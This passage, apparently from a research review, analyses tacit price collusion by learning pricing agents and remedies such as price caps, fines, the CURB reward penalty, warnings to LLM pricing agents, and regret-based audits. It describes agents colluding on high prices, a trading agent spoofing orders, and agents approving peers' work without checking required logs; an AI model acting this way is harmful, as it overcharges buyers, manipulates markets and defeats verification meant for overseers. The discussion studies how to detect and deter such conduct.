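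This is a gap between the third and fourth steps. An agent's policy changes because of differences in reward between the prices it tries, and trying different prices is also what separates the twins. The proof therefore applies fully only to a record that begins after prices have settled, such as one an outside analyst might receive from a firm whose software stopped experimenting years ago.

Changes in cost also provide information. If the cost of each product rose from 1 to 1.10, the twin's competitive price would rise to about 1.85 and each seller would sell 400 units. Colluding sellers that copied this price would each sell 392. A firm might easily miss this 2 per cent difference in noisy data.

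The number of experiments a seller needs depends on the noise. If its sales in a round typically vary by 100 units for unrelated reasons, it would need about eight price cuts to distinguish 585 from 512 with reasonable confidence. This small number assumes that the seller is choosing between two known markets, whereas a real firm has to estimate demand from scratch, often while its rival's prices are also changing. The sellers in Baek and colleagues' study estimated demand badly and ended up with high prices as a result.

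A reward term based on such experiments would contain an estimate of demand, so it would no longer be a simple rule about conduct. How well it worked as a penalty would depend on that estimate. Calibrated regret similarly uses price variation to test a seller from outside.

### Giving the reward more information

A developer can also give the term inputs that aren't in the seller's ordinary record, such as the rival's price. In the twins, adding it doesn't help until somebody changes a price, because the rival charges 1.77 in both markets.

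Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, does differ, at about 449 in the collusive market and 750 in the twin. But the firm needs to know μ to calculate it, and if it knew μ, it could already work out the competitive price. Low surplus isn't evidence of collusion, because a competitive market can also have low surplus if it is small or has high costs. The relevant comparison is with surplus at the competitive price, which would be 715 in the collusive market and is 750 in the twin.

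The developer could reward surplus without trying to detect anything. If both sellers maximise profit plus w times consumer surplus, the one-round equilibrium price satisfies

p − 1 = (1 − w) · μ / (1 − q).

With w at 0.5, the equilibrium price in the collusive market falls from 1.473 to about 1.24, which should lower what the sellers can earn by colluding. But the price in the twin also falls, from 1.77 to about 1.42, although the sellers there were not colluding. With w at 1, both sellers would price at cost.

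The agent's own policy is a more promising input. In the collusive market, each seller's policy sets a price of 1.473 after a rival undercuts, while the policies in the twin set 1.77 whether or not a rival undercuts. The developer can inspect this difference without knowing anything about demand. Sivachandran and Paleja penalize such responses, and their penalty is zero for a seller that always charges the competitive price.

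In practice, the method uses how often the agent has taken each action in recent rounds to estimate how strongly it responds. The penalty is therefore still a function of what the agent observes and does, so it satisfies the first step of the argument. The method requires some defections, which agents produce only while they are still experimenting.

This kind of penalty separates the twins, but it doesn't separate all collusion from all competition. A competitive seller also has a legitimate reason to respond to its rival, because it often has to follow a price cut. Conversely, sellers that reach high prices by misjudging demand may not respond to their rivals at all.

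### A price cap

The simplest counterexample to the argument is a cap on the seller's own price. Suppose the developer deducts 1,000 points, more than a seller could earn in a single round in either market, whenever the agent charges more than 1.50. A well-trained agent in the collusive market will then charge at most 1.50, which corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.06. This penalty depends only on the agent's own price, and it prevents almost all of the overcharge.

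In the twin, the same deduction would push both sellers well below their competitive price and cut each seller's profit by 28 per cent, from 321 to 232. The cap is also unreliable in the market the developer designed it for. If costs there rose by 0.10, the competitive price would be about 1.56, and the agent would lose points for charging it.

The developer could keep adjusting the cap as costs and demand change, but would have to know the competitive price at each moment to set it correctly. The difficulty would then lie in the developer's knowledge rather than in the agent's reward.

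### A strong claim and a weak one

These objections affect two claims that are easy to confuse. The stronger claim, that no reward term can discourage tacit collusion, is false, because a price cap and a reward for consumer surplus both do. The argument's four steps never supported this claim. They conclude only that a term can't treat the two markets differently, and a term could still lower prices in both.

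The weak claim is that no reward term using only what the firm knows can discourage tacit collusion without also discouraging lawful pricing. "Lawful" has to mean "competitive" here, because collusion between two independent learners is mostly lawful too. The twins prove the weak claim for a firm that knows only the settled record of prices, sales and profits.

The claim becomes a matter of degree when a firm knows more. A firm that has run good price experiments can estimate whether its price is the best reply to its rival's, and a firm that can inspect its agent's policy can see how the agent would respond to an undercut. Both methods are subject to error. Still, a penalty that caught most collusion and rarely affected competitive sellers would be valuable even if it failed in some specially constructed pair of markets. The twins show that collusion and competition cannot be perfectly separated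 using certain information, but they don't show how often a real firm would be in a market that resembles the wrong twin.

### Order cancellations

Some misconduct is much easier to penalise than collusion. Suppose a trading agent wants to buy shares cheaply. It enters an order to sell 10,000 shares slightly above the market price. Other traders take this as a sign of heavy supply and lower their prices. The agent then buys 500 shares and cancels its large order two seconds later. If it does this fifty times a day, its own log contains the whole pattern of large sell orders, small purchases and cancellations.

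A developer can deduct points each time the agent cancels a large order just after trading in the opposite direction. The developer does not need to know other traders' policies or what would have happened, including to the price, if the agent had acted differently.

The contrast with spoofing is imperfect, because spoofing has a pair of twins too. The American ban depends on whether the trader intended to cancel, and an honest trader might produce the same log on a day when news arrived just after its purchase. But the penalty would probably do an honest trader little harm, because such a trader seldom needs to trade in this sequence and could avoid doing so. The honest seller in the competitive twin can't avoid the penalty as easily, since 1.77 is its most profitable price in every round.

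## Penalties that have been tried against learned collusion

The simplest penalty on collusion applies when a seller's price exceeds a threshold. The developer has to choose both the threshold and the size of the penalty. In the standard two-seller market, sellers earn 0.234 each a round if both price at 1.50, and 0.337 if both price at the monopoly level of 1.925. With a threshold of 1.50, a flat penalty must therefore exceed 0.103 a round, or the pair will do better at the monopoly price. A smaller flat penalty might not lower the price at all, because it is the same at 1.55 as at 1.925, and a pair that incurs it earns the most at the monopoly price.

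A charge that grows with the price works more smoothly. If each seller loses k times the amount by which its price exceeds 1.50, the pair's most profitable price falls to about 1.67 when k is 0.30. Once k passes 0.41, the pair earns the most at 1.50, where no charge applies, so the charge acts as a price cap.

The threshold then determines the outcome. A threshold of 1.60 is only 0.13 above the competitive price of 1.473, but it lets two sellers earn 0.272 each, and their gain over competition is 43 per cent of the extra profit from full collusion. If the threshold is below 1.473, the penalty takes money from sellers that are competing. The developer therefore needs an up-to-date estimate of the competitive price.

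### Expected fines

A firm or regulator could instead run a test for collusion and fine any seller that fails it. Let d be the chance per round that the test catches a colluding seller, and a the chance that it wrongly flags a competitive one. At the monopoly price, collusion earns each seller about 0.114 a round more than competition. A competitive seller also risks a fine, so switching to collusion raises the expected fine only by (d − a) times its size. The smallest fine that removes the gain is

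F = 0.114 / (d − a).

If the test flags a colluder in 1 per cent of rounds and an innocent seller in 0.1 per cent, the fine must be about 12.7, or 57 rounds of competitive profit. The innocent seller then pays an average of 0.0127 a round in fines, which is 5.7 per cent of its profit.

That average cost depends only on d/a, the likelihood ratio that Harrington uses to compare definitions of a collusive algorithm.

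| Likelihood ratio (d/a) | Fine needed if d is 1% | Innocent seller's average loss of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 12.7 | 5.7% |
| 6 | 13.7 | 10% |
| 2 | 22.8 | 51% |

More frequent testing reduces the fine but not the innocent seller's loss, because that seller pays smaller fines more often. As the ratio approaches 1, both the fine and the innocent seller's loss grow without limit. A test of the settled record has a ratio of exactly 1 for the collusive market and its competitive twin, so no fine can deter the colluding sellers while sparing the competitive ones.

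A somewhat smaller fine can be enough, because collusion also breaks down if each seller would rather undercut. If the sellers use Friedman's trigger strategy and an undercutter still risks a fine in the round when it undercuts, the required expected fine falls to about 0.04 a round at a discount factor of 0.5. At 0.95 it is still about 0.11, so the fine can be only slightly smaller when sellers are patient.

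Learning programs may also overreact to rare, large fines. When a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.15 receives a fine of 12.7, it lowers its value estimate for the price it just charged by 1.9, more than a quarter of the 6.75 that charging the monopoly price forever is worth. It might abandon a price after one fine whether or not it had been colluding, much as Dou and colleagues' speculators stopped placing large orders after a few losses. The developer can avoid this by deducting the expected fine in every round, but must then estimate the chance of detection.

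### Penalising the response to a rival

Sivachandran and Paleja wanted a penalty that requires neither the competitive price nor a separate test for collusion. Their method, CURB, short for "Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection", penalises a seller for treating a rival that has defected differently from one that has cooperated. In each round the program does the following:

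1. It takes the last 500 rounds and counts a rival's price as a defection if it was below the median, and as cooperation otherwise.
2. It compares the prices the seller charged right after defections with those it charged right after cooperation.
3. It ignores any difference unless the seller's average price was lower after defections.
4. It deducts λ times the difference from the seller's reward.

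The measure of difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. It is 0 when the seller responds identically in both cases and 1 when the two sets of prices have nothing in common. For example, if a seller charges 1.78 in 80 per cent of rounds after cooperation and in 10 per cent after a defection, and 1.54 in the rest, the distance is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 0.35. Sivachandran and Paleja scale profits so that the monopoly profit is 1, which makes the competitive profit about 0.66. The penalty would therefore cancel the whole gain from collusion, which is about 0.34.

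### The lower bound and the theorem

A seller cannot escape the penalty by punishing almost imperceptibly, because a punishment deters only if it costs the rival something. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that in any working scheme the distance is at least

ε* = (1 − δ) · Δ* / (highest profit − lowest profit),

where Δ* is the discounted profit that a defector loses through the punishment. The proof relies on the fact that changing the punisher's behaviour by a given distance can change the defector's expected profit in a round by at most that distance times the range of profits.

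On the usual price grid, a seller's profit ranges from about 0.092 to 0.427, a difference of 0.335. Friedman's trigger lowers a defector's profit by 0.114 in every later round, so the bound on the distance is 0.114/0.335, or 0.34. The actual distance is 1, because the seller switches entirely from a price of 1.925 to 1.473. The forgiving version lowers the defector's profit by 0.114 only once, which reduces the bound to 0.017.

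The theorem concerns Abreu's simple penal codes. If the learning process comes to rest at such a code, and λ is larger than

λ* = (highest profit − lowest profit) / (ε* − 2η),

then the code contains no punishment. Here η is the error rate of the rule that labels prices as defections, and it has to be below ε*/2. The theorem also assumes two sellers, a finite set of prices, a cooperative path without randomness, policies that do not change over time, and a distance calculated from the exact policy instead of from recent prices. It doesn't guarantee that learning comes to rest or that the final price is competitive.

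To meet these conditions, even with a perfect labelling rule, λ would have to exceed about 2.9 for Friedman's trigger and about 58 for the forgiving version. For the forgiving version, the rule would also have to label more than 99 per cent of prices correctly. Sivachandran and Paleja never set λ above 0.5, so the theorem doesn't explain their experimental results.

One step of the proof also looks doubtful. In the exact version of CURB, the penalty depends on the seller's whole policy, so in any round it is the same for every price the seller could charge. Such a constant does not change which price has the highest estimated value, a point made in the proof. Yet the step that rules out punishment relies on comparing whole policies, while a Q-learner compares individual prices. Two colluding sellers might therefore keep colluding however large λ is. In the version that uses 500 rounds of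 prices, charging one price instead of another changes the estimated distance by only about 0.004. The experiments are therefore better evidence for CURB than the theorem is.

### Invented experiences of undercutting

The penalty has no effect on two sellers that each charge 1.925 regardless of what the other does, because the distance is then zero. Such sellers may never learn that undercutting would earn them more.

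CURB therefore includes what Sivachandran and Paleja call belief injection. Every 100 rounds, each seller also learns from five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival keeps its price high. The reward in each is the profit that the demand formula gives for those prices. Belief injection is not a penalty and has no formal guarantee. It also requires the developer to know demand well enough to calculate profits that the seller has never earned. A developer who knew demand that well, and also knew both sellers' costs, could calculate the competitive price directly.

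### Results with Q-learners and neural networks

Sivachandran and Paleja ran the two-seller market 20 times for each setting, with three million rounds per run. They report the profit gain, which they call a collusion index.

| Training | Average prices of the two sellers | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.814 and 1.824 | 0.882 |
| CURB with λ = 0.2 | 1.473 and 1.475 | 0.003 |
| CURB with λ = 0.5 | 1.473 and 1.475 | 0.002 |

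(An appendix lists the production cost as zero, but the competitive price would then be about 0.50, so the cost must have been 1 as usual.)

A λ of 0.05 made little difference, and 0.10 removed part of the collusion. The results in the table required both the penalty and belief injection. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone only partly reduced the profit gain, and belief injection alone left it close to the level without intervention. Another measure of difference also reduced collusion, but less than total variation distance did.

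With three sellers, CURB needed a λ of 0.5 to bring the profit gain near zero. It also substantially reduced collusion between sellers that used deep Q-networks instead of tables.

In a Cournot market, sellers choose how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. Sivachandran and Paleja set the price at 200 minus total output. Two competitive sellers each produce 66.7 units and earn 4,444, while two colluding sellers each produce 50 and earn 5,000. Defection now means producing more than the median. CURB with λ at 0.5 eliminated the profit gain. As an alternative, Sivachandran and Paleja made it harder for sellers to observe each other's output, which reduced the gain only partly.

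They also forced one trained seller to cut its price. When the sellers had trained without an intervention, its rival cut its price too. After training with the penalty alone at λ = 0.5, the rival did not respond, so the penalty changes the conduct it targets. But every seller in these markets trained with the same intervention. A firm controls only its own agent, and the experiments don't show what happens when that agent competes with a rival trained for profit alone.

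### Competitive sellers that CURB would penalise

Sivachandran and Paleja assume that a punishment scheme holds prices up, and they describe this as a modelling assumption based on Calvano and colleagues' results. The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* both suggest that high prices are often not held up this way. The penalty can still affect sellers without a punishment scheme, because most of those in the audit cut their prices after an undercut, whatever the reason. It would not affect Baek and colleagues' sellers, which ignore their rivals.

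The rule for spotting defections is a bigger problem, because when prices vary, some fall below the median whether the sellers are colluding or competing. Suppose costs switch between 1 and 1.10 every 50 rounds, and two competitive sellers charge 1.473 when costs are low and 1.563 when they are high. After one seller charges the lower price, the other charges it in the next round about 98 per cent of the time, because costs are usually still low. The distance is then 0.96, and with λ at 0.5 the penalty is 0.48, roughly three-quarters of a competitive profit.

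Either seller could avoid the penalty by always charging 1.52, which would cost it only about 1 per cent of its profit. The penalty would thus encourage competitive sellers to stop passing on changes in cost. Sivachandran and Paleja are right that the penalty is zero for a seller that always charges the competitive price, but a fixed price stays competitive only if the competitive price never changes. Costs and demand were constant in their main two-seller experiments.

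A developer could choose a better rule, such as one that adjusts for costs, and Sivachandran and Paleja consider this flexibility an advantage. But a rule that distinguishes retaliation from ordinary price matching would require much of the information that CURB was supposed to do without.

CURB counts against the strong claim that no reward term can discourage tacit collusion. Its penalty depends in principle on the agent's whole policy, which can't be observed in a single round, but the program can estimate enough of that policy from 500 rounds of prices. The penalty alone lowered the profit gain. CURB does not refute the weak claim, because its penalty can also fall on competitive sellers, and bringing the profit gain near zero required knowledge of demand.

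### Warnings, damages and an extra seller

A firm that uses a language model to set prices often can't retrain it, but it can change the instructions or the profit figures the model receives. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried both with DeepSeek-V3.1 in the standard two-seller market. Garra gave the sellers one of Fish and colleagues' two sets of instructions, either the cautious set, which had produced higher prices, or the exploratory set.

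Garra tested three interventions:

- a warning in the instructions that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and may act against sustained supra-competitive pricing;
- expected damages, deducted from the profit that each seller sees;
- an additional seller that charges a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 in each round.

Each combination of instructions and intervention had seven runs of 300 rounds. The table shows averages over the last 50.

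| Intervention | Price, cautious | Collusion index, cautious | Runs above the competitive price, cautious | Price, exploratory | Collusion index, exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | −0.09 |
| Additional seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | −0.57 |

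The warning more than halved the index under the cautious instructions, but most runs stayed above the competitive price. Damages brought the average close to that price. Under the exploratory instructions, sellers were already charging less than the competitive price, and their prices were slightly higher with a warning or damages than without. Seven runs are too few to tell whether this increase, or the difference between the warning and damages, was due to chance. Garra calls the estimates exploratory.

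The index uses a different scale when a seller is added, because a third seller lowers the competitive price for the other two to 1.389 and their monopoly price to 1.563. An index of −0.37 therefore means a price only 0.064 below the competitive one. The sellers could have earned more by charging more, so Garra doubts that a regulator should aim for this result. Adding a seller is also a much larger intervention than changing a reward.

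Expected damages are the closest of the three to a penalty in an agent's reward. In each round, they equal the seller's accumulated damages times the probability of detection. The accumulated damages grow with the seller's overcharge (its sales times the amount by which its price exceeds 1.473) and fade over time. At a constant price, they settle at 1.5 times one round's overcharge. The probability of detection is zero for the first 24 rounds. After that it is at least 2 per cent, and it rises once the average collusion index over the last 25 rounds passes 0.2. Sudden price rises increase it further.

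With 100 buyers and both sellers holding their prices constant, this works out as follows:

| Price both sellers charge | Profit before damages | Probability of detection | Damages deducted | Profit after damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 22.3 | 2% | 0 | 22.3 |
| 1.65 | 28.9 | 17% | 2.1 | 26.9 |
| 1.925 | 33.7 | 66% | 16.3 | 17.4 |

The damages make the monopoly price unprofitable, but two sellers charging 1.65 would still earn about a fifth more than competitive sellers. Garra's sellers ended well below that price, perhaps because they saw their profits fall at high prices and did not search for a profitable middle range. More capable sellers might find that range. Garra chose the formula's settings by judgement, and a stricter version could remove the gain. Any version would still require the competitive price, because the overcharge is measured from it.

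The sellers did not know the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. Garra also reports fewer mentions of price wars under every intervention, but the count without an intervention seems to cover 42 runs, while the others cover 14 each. If so, there were about 38 mentions per run without an intervention, 36 with the warning, 48 with damages and 11 with the additional seller, so only the additional seller made a large difference.

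Garra's sellers also kept following each other's prices. Under the cautious instructions, when damages applied, a price cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of about 0.04 by the competitor in the next round, compared with 0.02 without any intervention. These estimates are imprecise, but they show that sellers can charge close to the competitive price while still responding to each other in a way that CURB would penalise.

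### Penalties for more competent agents

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, found that a penalty for harm may have to grow as agents become more competent. They studied a game about checking work, not setting prices. Two agents review each other's work, and the rules let them approve it only after receiving the complete log, but their reward depends on whether the work was correct. If a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and approving faulty work carries an extra penalty of λ, then approving without the log is worthwhile unless λ is at least (4p − 2)/(1 − p), where p is the share of work that is correct. This threshold is about 11 when p is 87 per cent, 36 at 95 per cent and 196 at 99 per cent. The penalty has to grow because it applies less often as mistakes become rarer. Luo and colleagues instead rewarded agents for basing their verdicts on the log, and the share of episodes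 in which both approved without it fell from 65 to 1 per cent.

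## Tests of a single seller's conduct and changes to market rules

A regulator could check the prices agents have charged instead of changing what they are rewarded for. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a test that examines one seller at a time. They treat a seller as non-collusive if its prices were close to the most profitable ones, given the demand it faced at the time. The regulator doesn't need the rivals' programs, and a seller can pass the test regardless of what its rivals do.

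### Calibrated regret

The test measures how much a seller could have gained by replacing its prices. A replacement rule σ swaps each price for another wherever it occurs in the record, for example 1.66 for every 1.925. Calibrated regret is the average gain from the best such rule over T rounds:

regret = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ) ]

Here c is the seller's cost, pₜ is the price it charged in round t, and xₜ(p) is the share of buyers it would have served at price p, given its rivals' prices in that round. If both sellers in the standard market charge 1.925, each earns 0.337 but could have earned 0.412 by charging 1.66, so its regret is about 0.074 a round. If both charge 1.473, each seller's regret is zero.

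The calculation holds the rival's price in each round fixed, so it ignores any later retaliation. A patient seller may have good reason to stay at 1.925 if an undercut would start a price war, but it still fails the test. The test can therefore detect a reward-punishment scheme without examining what would happen after a deviation. A seller that stays at 1.925 because it never discovered the undercut also fails, so the dispute over whether Q-learners really collude hardly affects the result.

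Passing the calibrated regret test is meant to show that a seller did not collude, but failing it doesn't prove that the seller did. Hartline and colleagues think regulators can still require every pricing algorithm to pass, because known algorithms bring calibrated regret towards zero against any rival.

Calibrated regret is calculated separately for each price a seller charges, so sellers can use what they know about demand. Two hotels that raise their prices on weekdays, when business travellers arrive, can both pass. A weaker measure, called external regret, compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could exploit this. In their example, a seller with a cost of 0.10 recognises buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its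 rival. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, and no single price would have earned more, so its external regret is not positive. But replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have added about 0.013, so its calibrated regret is positive.

### The audit

The regulator can't observe what a seller would have sold at other prices, so it has to estimate this from the seller's own experiments. The seller's program must choose its price at random in each round, with at least a small probability for every available price. The audit then has four steps:

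1. The seller hands over its price probabilities, the prices it charged and its sales.
2. The regulator divides the sales in each round by the probability of the price charged, and enters zero for every other price.
3. It uses these estimates to calculate the regret at every cost the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest result.
4. It adds a margin of error, and the seller passes if the total is at most twice a target level.

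The division in the second step corrects for how rarely the seller tries a price. If the seller charges 1.66 in 1 per cent of rounds and serves 62.2 per cent of buyers each time, the regulator enters 0.622/0.01 = 62.2 in those rounds and zero in the rest. The average over all rounds is 0.622, the correct share.

A competitive seller can experiment by pricing at random in 15 per cent of rounds. This gives each of the 15 prices in the standard market a probability of at least 1 per cent and lowers the seller's profit by only about 3 per cent. These experiments might also disrupt collusion, since rivals would see constant undercutting.

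The amount of data required is a much bigger obstacle. Suppose the regulator wants 95 per cent confidence and sets the target at 0.037, which puts the limit on regret at 0.074. By the paper's formula, the margin of error alone exceeds that limit until the seller has completed about 30 billion rounds. At one price a second, this would take more than 900 years, and until then even a perfectly competitive seller would fail.

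The audit needs so much data partly because it assumes almost nothing about demand, which may change adversarially from round to round. A regulator that assumes demand is fairly stable could probably run the audit with far less data.

### Prices a seller never charges

A seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as a preference for 2.99 over 3.00, so *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped the requirement that a seller try every price. For an untried price, the new audit assumes the highest sales that the data allow. Because sales can't rise with the price, this is the estimate for the nearest lower price that the seller might have charged in that round. If there is no such price, the audit assumes that every buyer would have bought.

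In the standard market, a competitive seller could leave out 1.93 without consequences, because that price would be unprofitable even if the seller sold as much as it does at 1.89. Leaving out 1.55 is riskier, because the audit would assume the seller could have sold as much at 1.55 as it does at 1.51, which gives it a regret of about 0.016. A seller that charged 1.473 in every round would fail badly. With no record of its sales at higher prices, the audit would assume it could have charged 1.97 without losing any buyers and earned 0.234 more.

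The burden of proof is therefore on the seller. Hartline and colleagues prove that, given enough data, no test that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret can be more lenient than this one. They concede that the audit still requires a lot of data, which makes it most suitable for online markets with very frequent transactions.

The audit tests what a seller did, not its program. If a program flips a coin to decide whether to collude and the coin comes up "compete", the seller passes. Hartline and colleagues defend this by arguing that observed data can't reveal what the program would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

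### Regret as a reward term

The audit can distinguish the collusive market from its competitive twin because it uses a seller's price experiments to estimate demand. If the sellers never experiment, they fail the audit in both markets.

A firm could also use regret as a penalty, since it depends only on the firm's cost and on what its agent observes and does. Suppose the firm knows demand and deducts λ times the profit that the agent missed in each round. If u is the agent's profit and u* is the most it could have earned against the rival's price, the reward is

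u − λ · (u* − u) = (1 + λ) · u − λ · u*.

The agent's own price in that round doesn't affect u*, so its most profitable reply stays the same, and a competitive seller incurs no penalty in either market. But the penalty multiplies the gain from undercutting by 1 + λ. When λ is 1, the lowest discount factor at which Friedman's trigger sustains the monopoly price rises from 0.39 to 0.79. At a discount factor of 0.95, a λ of about 1.4 is enough to make the monopoly price unsustainable, even if only one of the two sellers has the penalty.

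Smaller overcharges are harder to remove because, near the competitive price, a seller's regret is tiny compared with what the pair gains by raising prices together. Even with λ at 10 for both sellers, they would earn the most by charging about 1.53.

This is the best candidate so far for a reward term that penalises collusion without penalising competition, but it relies on knowing demand. A firm that estimates u* from noisy sales will tend to overestimate it, because the price that looks best is often one whose sales were high by chance. The reward term would then penalise the firm's agent even when it priced competitively. If the firm instead calculates regret over a whole month and deducts it at the end, the agent gets little information about which of its prices caused the penalty.

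### The false-cost loophole

A high price may be the best reply for a seller with high costs. At 1.925 each seller serves 36.5 per cent of buyers, and the condition for a best reply is

c = 1.925 − 0.25/(1 − 0.365) = 1.531.

A colluding seller would therefore have no regret if its cost were 1.53 instead of 1. It may not have to lie about its cost, because the audit uses the most favourable cost that the regulator considers plausible. If the regulator knows that costs can't exceed 1.20, the lowest possible regret is about 0.030. At the more typical collusive price of 1.77, a cost of 1.34 is enough to pass the audit.

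Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. Two Q-learners with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The lower-cost seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, that seller would pass if the regulator thought 0.30 was plausible, even though nobody had given its program a false cost.

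Regulators could investigate costs in each industry, or require pricing software to log the cost its user enters. A log doesn't help if the user enters a false number. Hartline and colleagues reply that firms could always pretend to have high costs, with or without algorithms. That is true, but the audit was supposed to work without the regulator knowing the seller's circumstances, and its result depends heavily on the seller's costs.

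### High prices without threats

Regret-minimising algorithms do not safeguard competition when only one seller uses them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers of an identical product that costs nothing to make. Buyers will pay up to 1, and all of them buy from the cheaper seller. When the sellers choose from 100 evenly spaced prices, the competitive price is at most 0.02.

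One seller, the learner, commits to an algorithm whose regret vanishes over time. The other then chooses a fixed distribution of prices and draws from it in every round, whatever the learner does, so it cannot threaten or punish the learner.

Suppose the random seller picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the learner charges p, it sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.50. The learner therefore settles on 0.50 and earns 0.25 a round. The random seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.50 and earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far more than the competitive price.

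The random seller can do better by choosing its distribution carefully. If it charges more than p with probability v/p, for every p between v and 1, the learner earns v at any price in that range. Adjusting the distribution slightly makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The random seller then undercuts the learner most of the time and earns v · ln(1/v), which is highest when v is 1/e, or about 0.37. Both sellers then earn about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same result numerically for up to 200 prices. Their general proof guarantees only that prices stay above a small constant fraction of the monopoly price.

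They also prove that a learner with vanishing calibrated regret and a seller using a suitable fixed price distribution form an approximate Nash equilibrium, even when each seller can choose any algorithm. The seller with the fixed distribution gains nothing by permanently cutting its prices, because the learner would cut its prices too. High prices can therefore persist although neither seller makes threats or fails to optimise over the long run. This is a problem for Harrington's definition of collusion and for any penalty that depends on detecting retaliation.

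Hartline and colleagues reply that both sellers have to pass the audit. The learner would pass, but the other seller would fail because it earns 0.37 a round against a rival that almost always charges about 0.98, when it could have earned about 0.97 by charging just under that price. If every seller's calibrated regret vanishes, average play approaches a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, which is their standard for competition. So although collusion depends on how sellers interact, a regulator could prevent it by testing every seller individually.

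Such a rule might be hard to apply to a shop that prints a price list once a year and uses no algorithm. Hartline (2026) also points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a regulator can't distinguish a seller who commits to a high price strategically from one who posts it out of ignorance. Both would fail the test, so the regulator would have to accept penalising some sellers for being bad at pricing.

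### Information that learners create

Some regulators and legislators want to stop pricing programs from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that a complete ban would conflict with learning. They start from correlated equilibrium, which can be pictured as a mediator privately recommending to each player an action that no player can gain by departing from. The equilibrium is information-value-free if every player could do equally well by ignoring the mediator and always taking one fixed action.

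A computer given a full description of the game can find such an equilibrium efficiently, but the paper proves that a broad class of learning algorithms can fail to reach one. For any learner with vanishing calibrated regret, paired with an opponent that changes its behaviour gradually, there are games in which their play never comes close to such an equilibrium.

The proof builds on a simple example in which the learner has three actions and its environment changes halfway through 1,000 rounds.

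| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per round, first 500 rounds | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Profit per round, last 500 rounds | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A learner without regret doesn't know that a change is coming, so it must choose action 1 in the first half, which earns it 250. After the change, it can keep choosing action 1 for at most 250 rounds. If it continued longer, it would have earned more by replacing action 1 with action 3 throughout. It must then choose action 2 for at least 250 rounds. Its total profit is at least 250, whereas no fixed action would have earned more than zero. The learner's choices are now correlated with its environment, and this correlation is valuable information.

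In the full result, the gradually changing opponent replaces the environment. The learners observe only their own payoffs, so hiding rivals' prices from a program would not remove this kind of implicit channel. Hartline and colleagues conclude that regulators should separate information needed for optimisation from information that predictably supports high prices.

The result shows less about current law than Hartline and colleagues suggest. Their proof uses specially constructed games, which they acknowledge may not be representative. They also count the new California and New York statutes among the measures they criticise, but both statutes are aimed mainly at shared software. The result is a better argument against a rule requiring learning programs to behave independently in every respect.

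### Pricing wrappers

Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner propose that regulators require firms to attach a monitoring program, or "pricing wrapper", to their pricing software. As Hartline and colleagues describe the proposal, the wrapper and the original software together must satisfy a no-regret condition. In the standard market, for example, a wrapper might detect that a seller would have earned more at 1.66 than at 1.925 and start replacing the higher price.

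The regulator would have to specify the wrapper and check that firms use it, but wouldn't need to understand the software inside. The wrapper needs a reliable estimate of the profit at other prices. It would also need the firm's true cost, since a wrapper using a cost of 1.53 would leave a price of 1.925 unchanged. Its advantage over an audit is that it corrects prices while the firm is trading.

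### Rules set by a platform

An online marketplace decides which sellers its buyers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied rules that give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices. The marketplace can apply a simple version of these rules using only posted prices, without knowing costs or demand.

Suppose a platform displays only the cheaper of the two sellers in the standard market and alternates between them when their prices are equal. Under this rule, two colluding sellers would do best by both charging about 1.80, which earns each an average of 0.276 a round. A seller who undercuts that price by a penny almost doubles its profit for the round, whereas without the rule the best undercut from the monopoly price raises profit by only 22 per cent. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of 1. But patient sellers could still collude, because the discount factor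 they need rises only from 0.39 to about 0.5.

If they did, the rule would harm buyers, who would see only one product. Consumer surplus would be about 0.29 per buyer, compared with 0.33 when the platform displays both products at 1.925. In simulations with Q-learners, Johnson and co-authors found that a platform might need rules that depend on past prices and treat sellers unequally, for example by continuing to favour a seller that has cut its price. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale may also have little reason to push prices down.

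Platforms may be more directly responsible when they supply the pricing software. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that highly collusive prices arise only if somebody chooses the settings of the sellers' algorithms jointly, and that prices stay close to competitive when the settings are chosen competitively. If that is right, regulators should look first at whoever chooses the settings. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a reason for caution, because they found an equilibrium in which neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm on its own.

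### Auction formats

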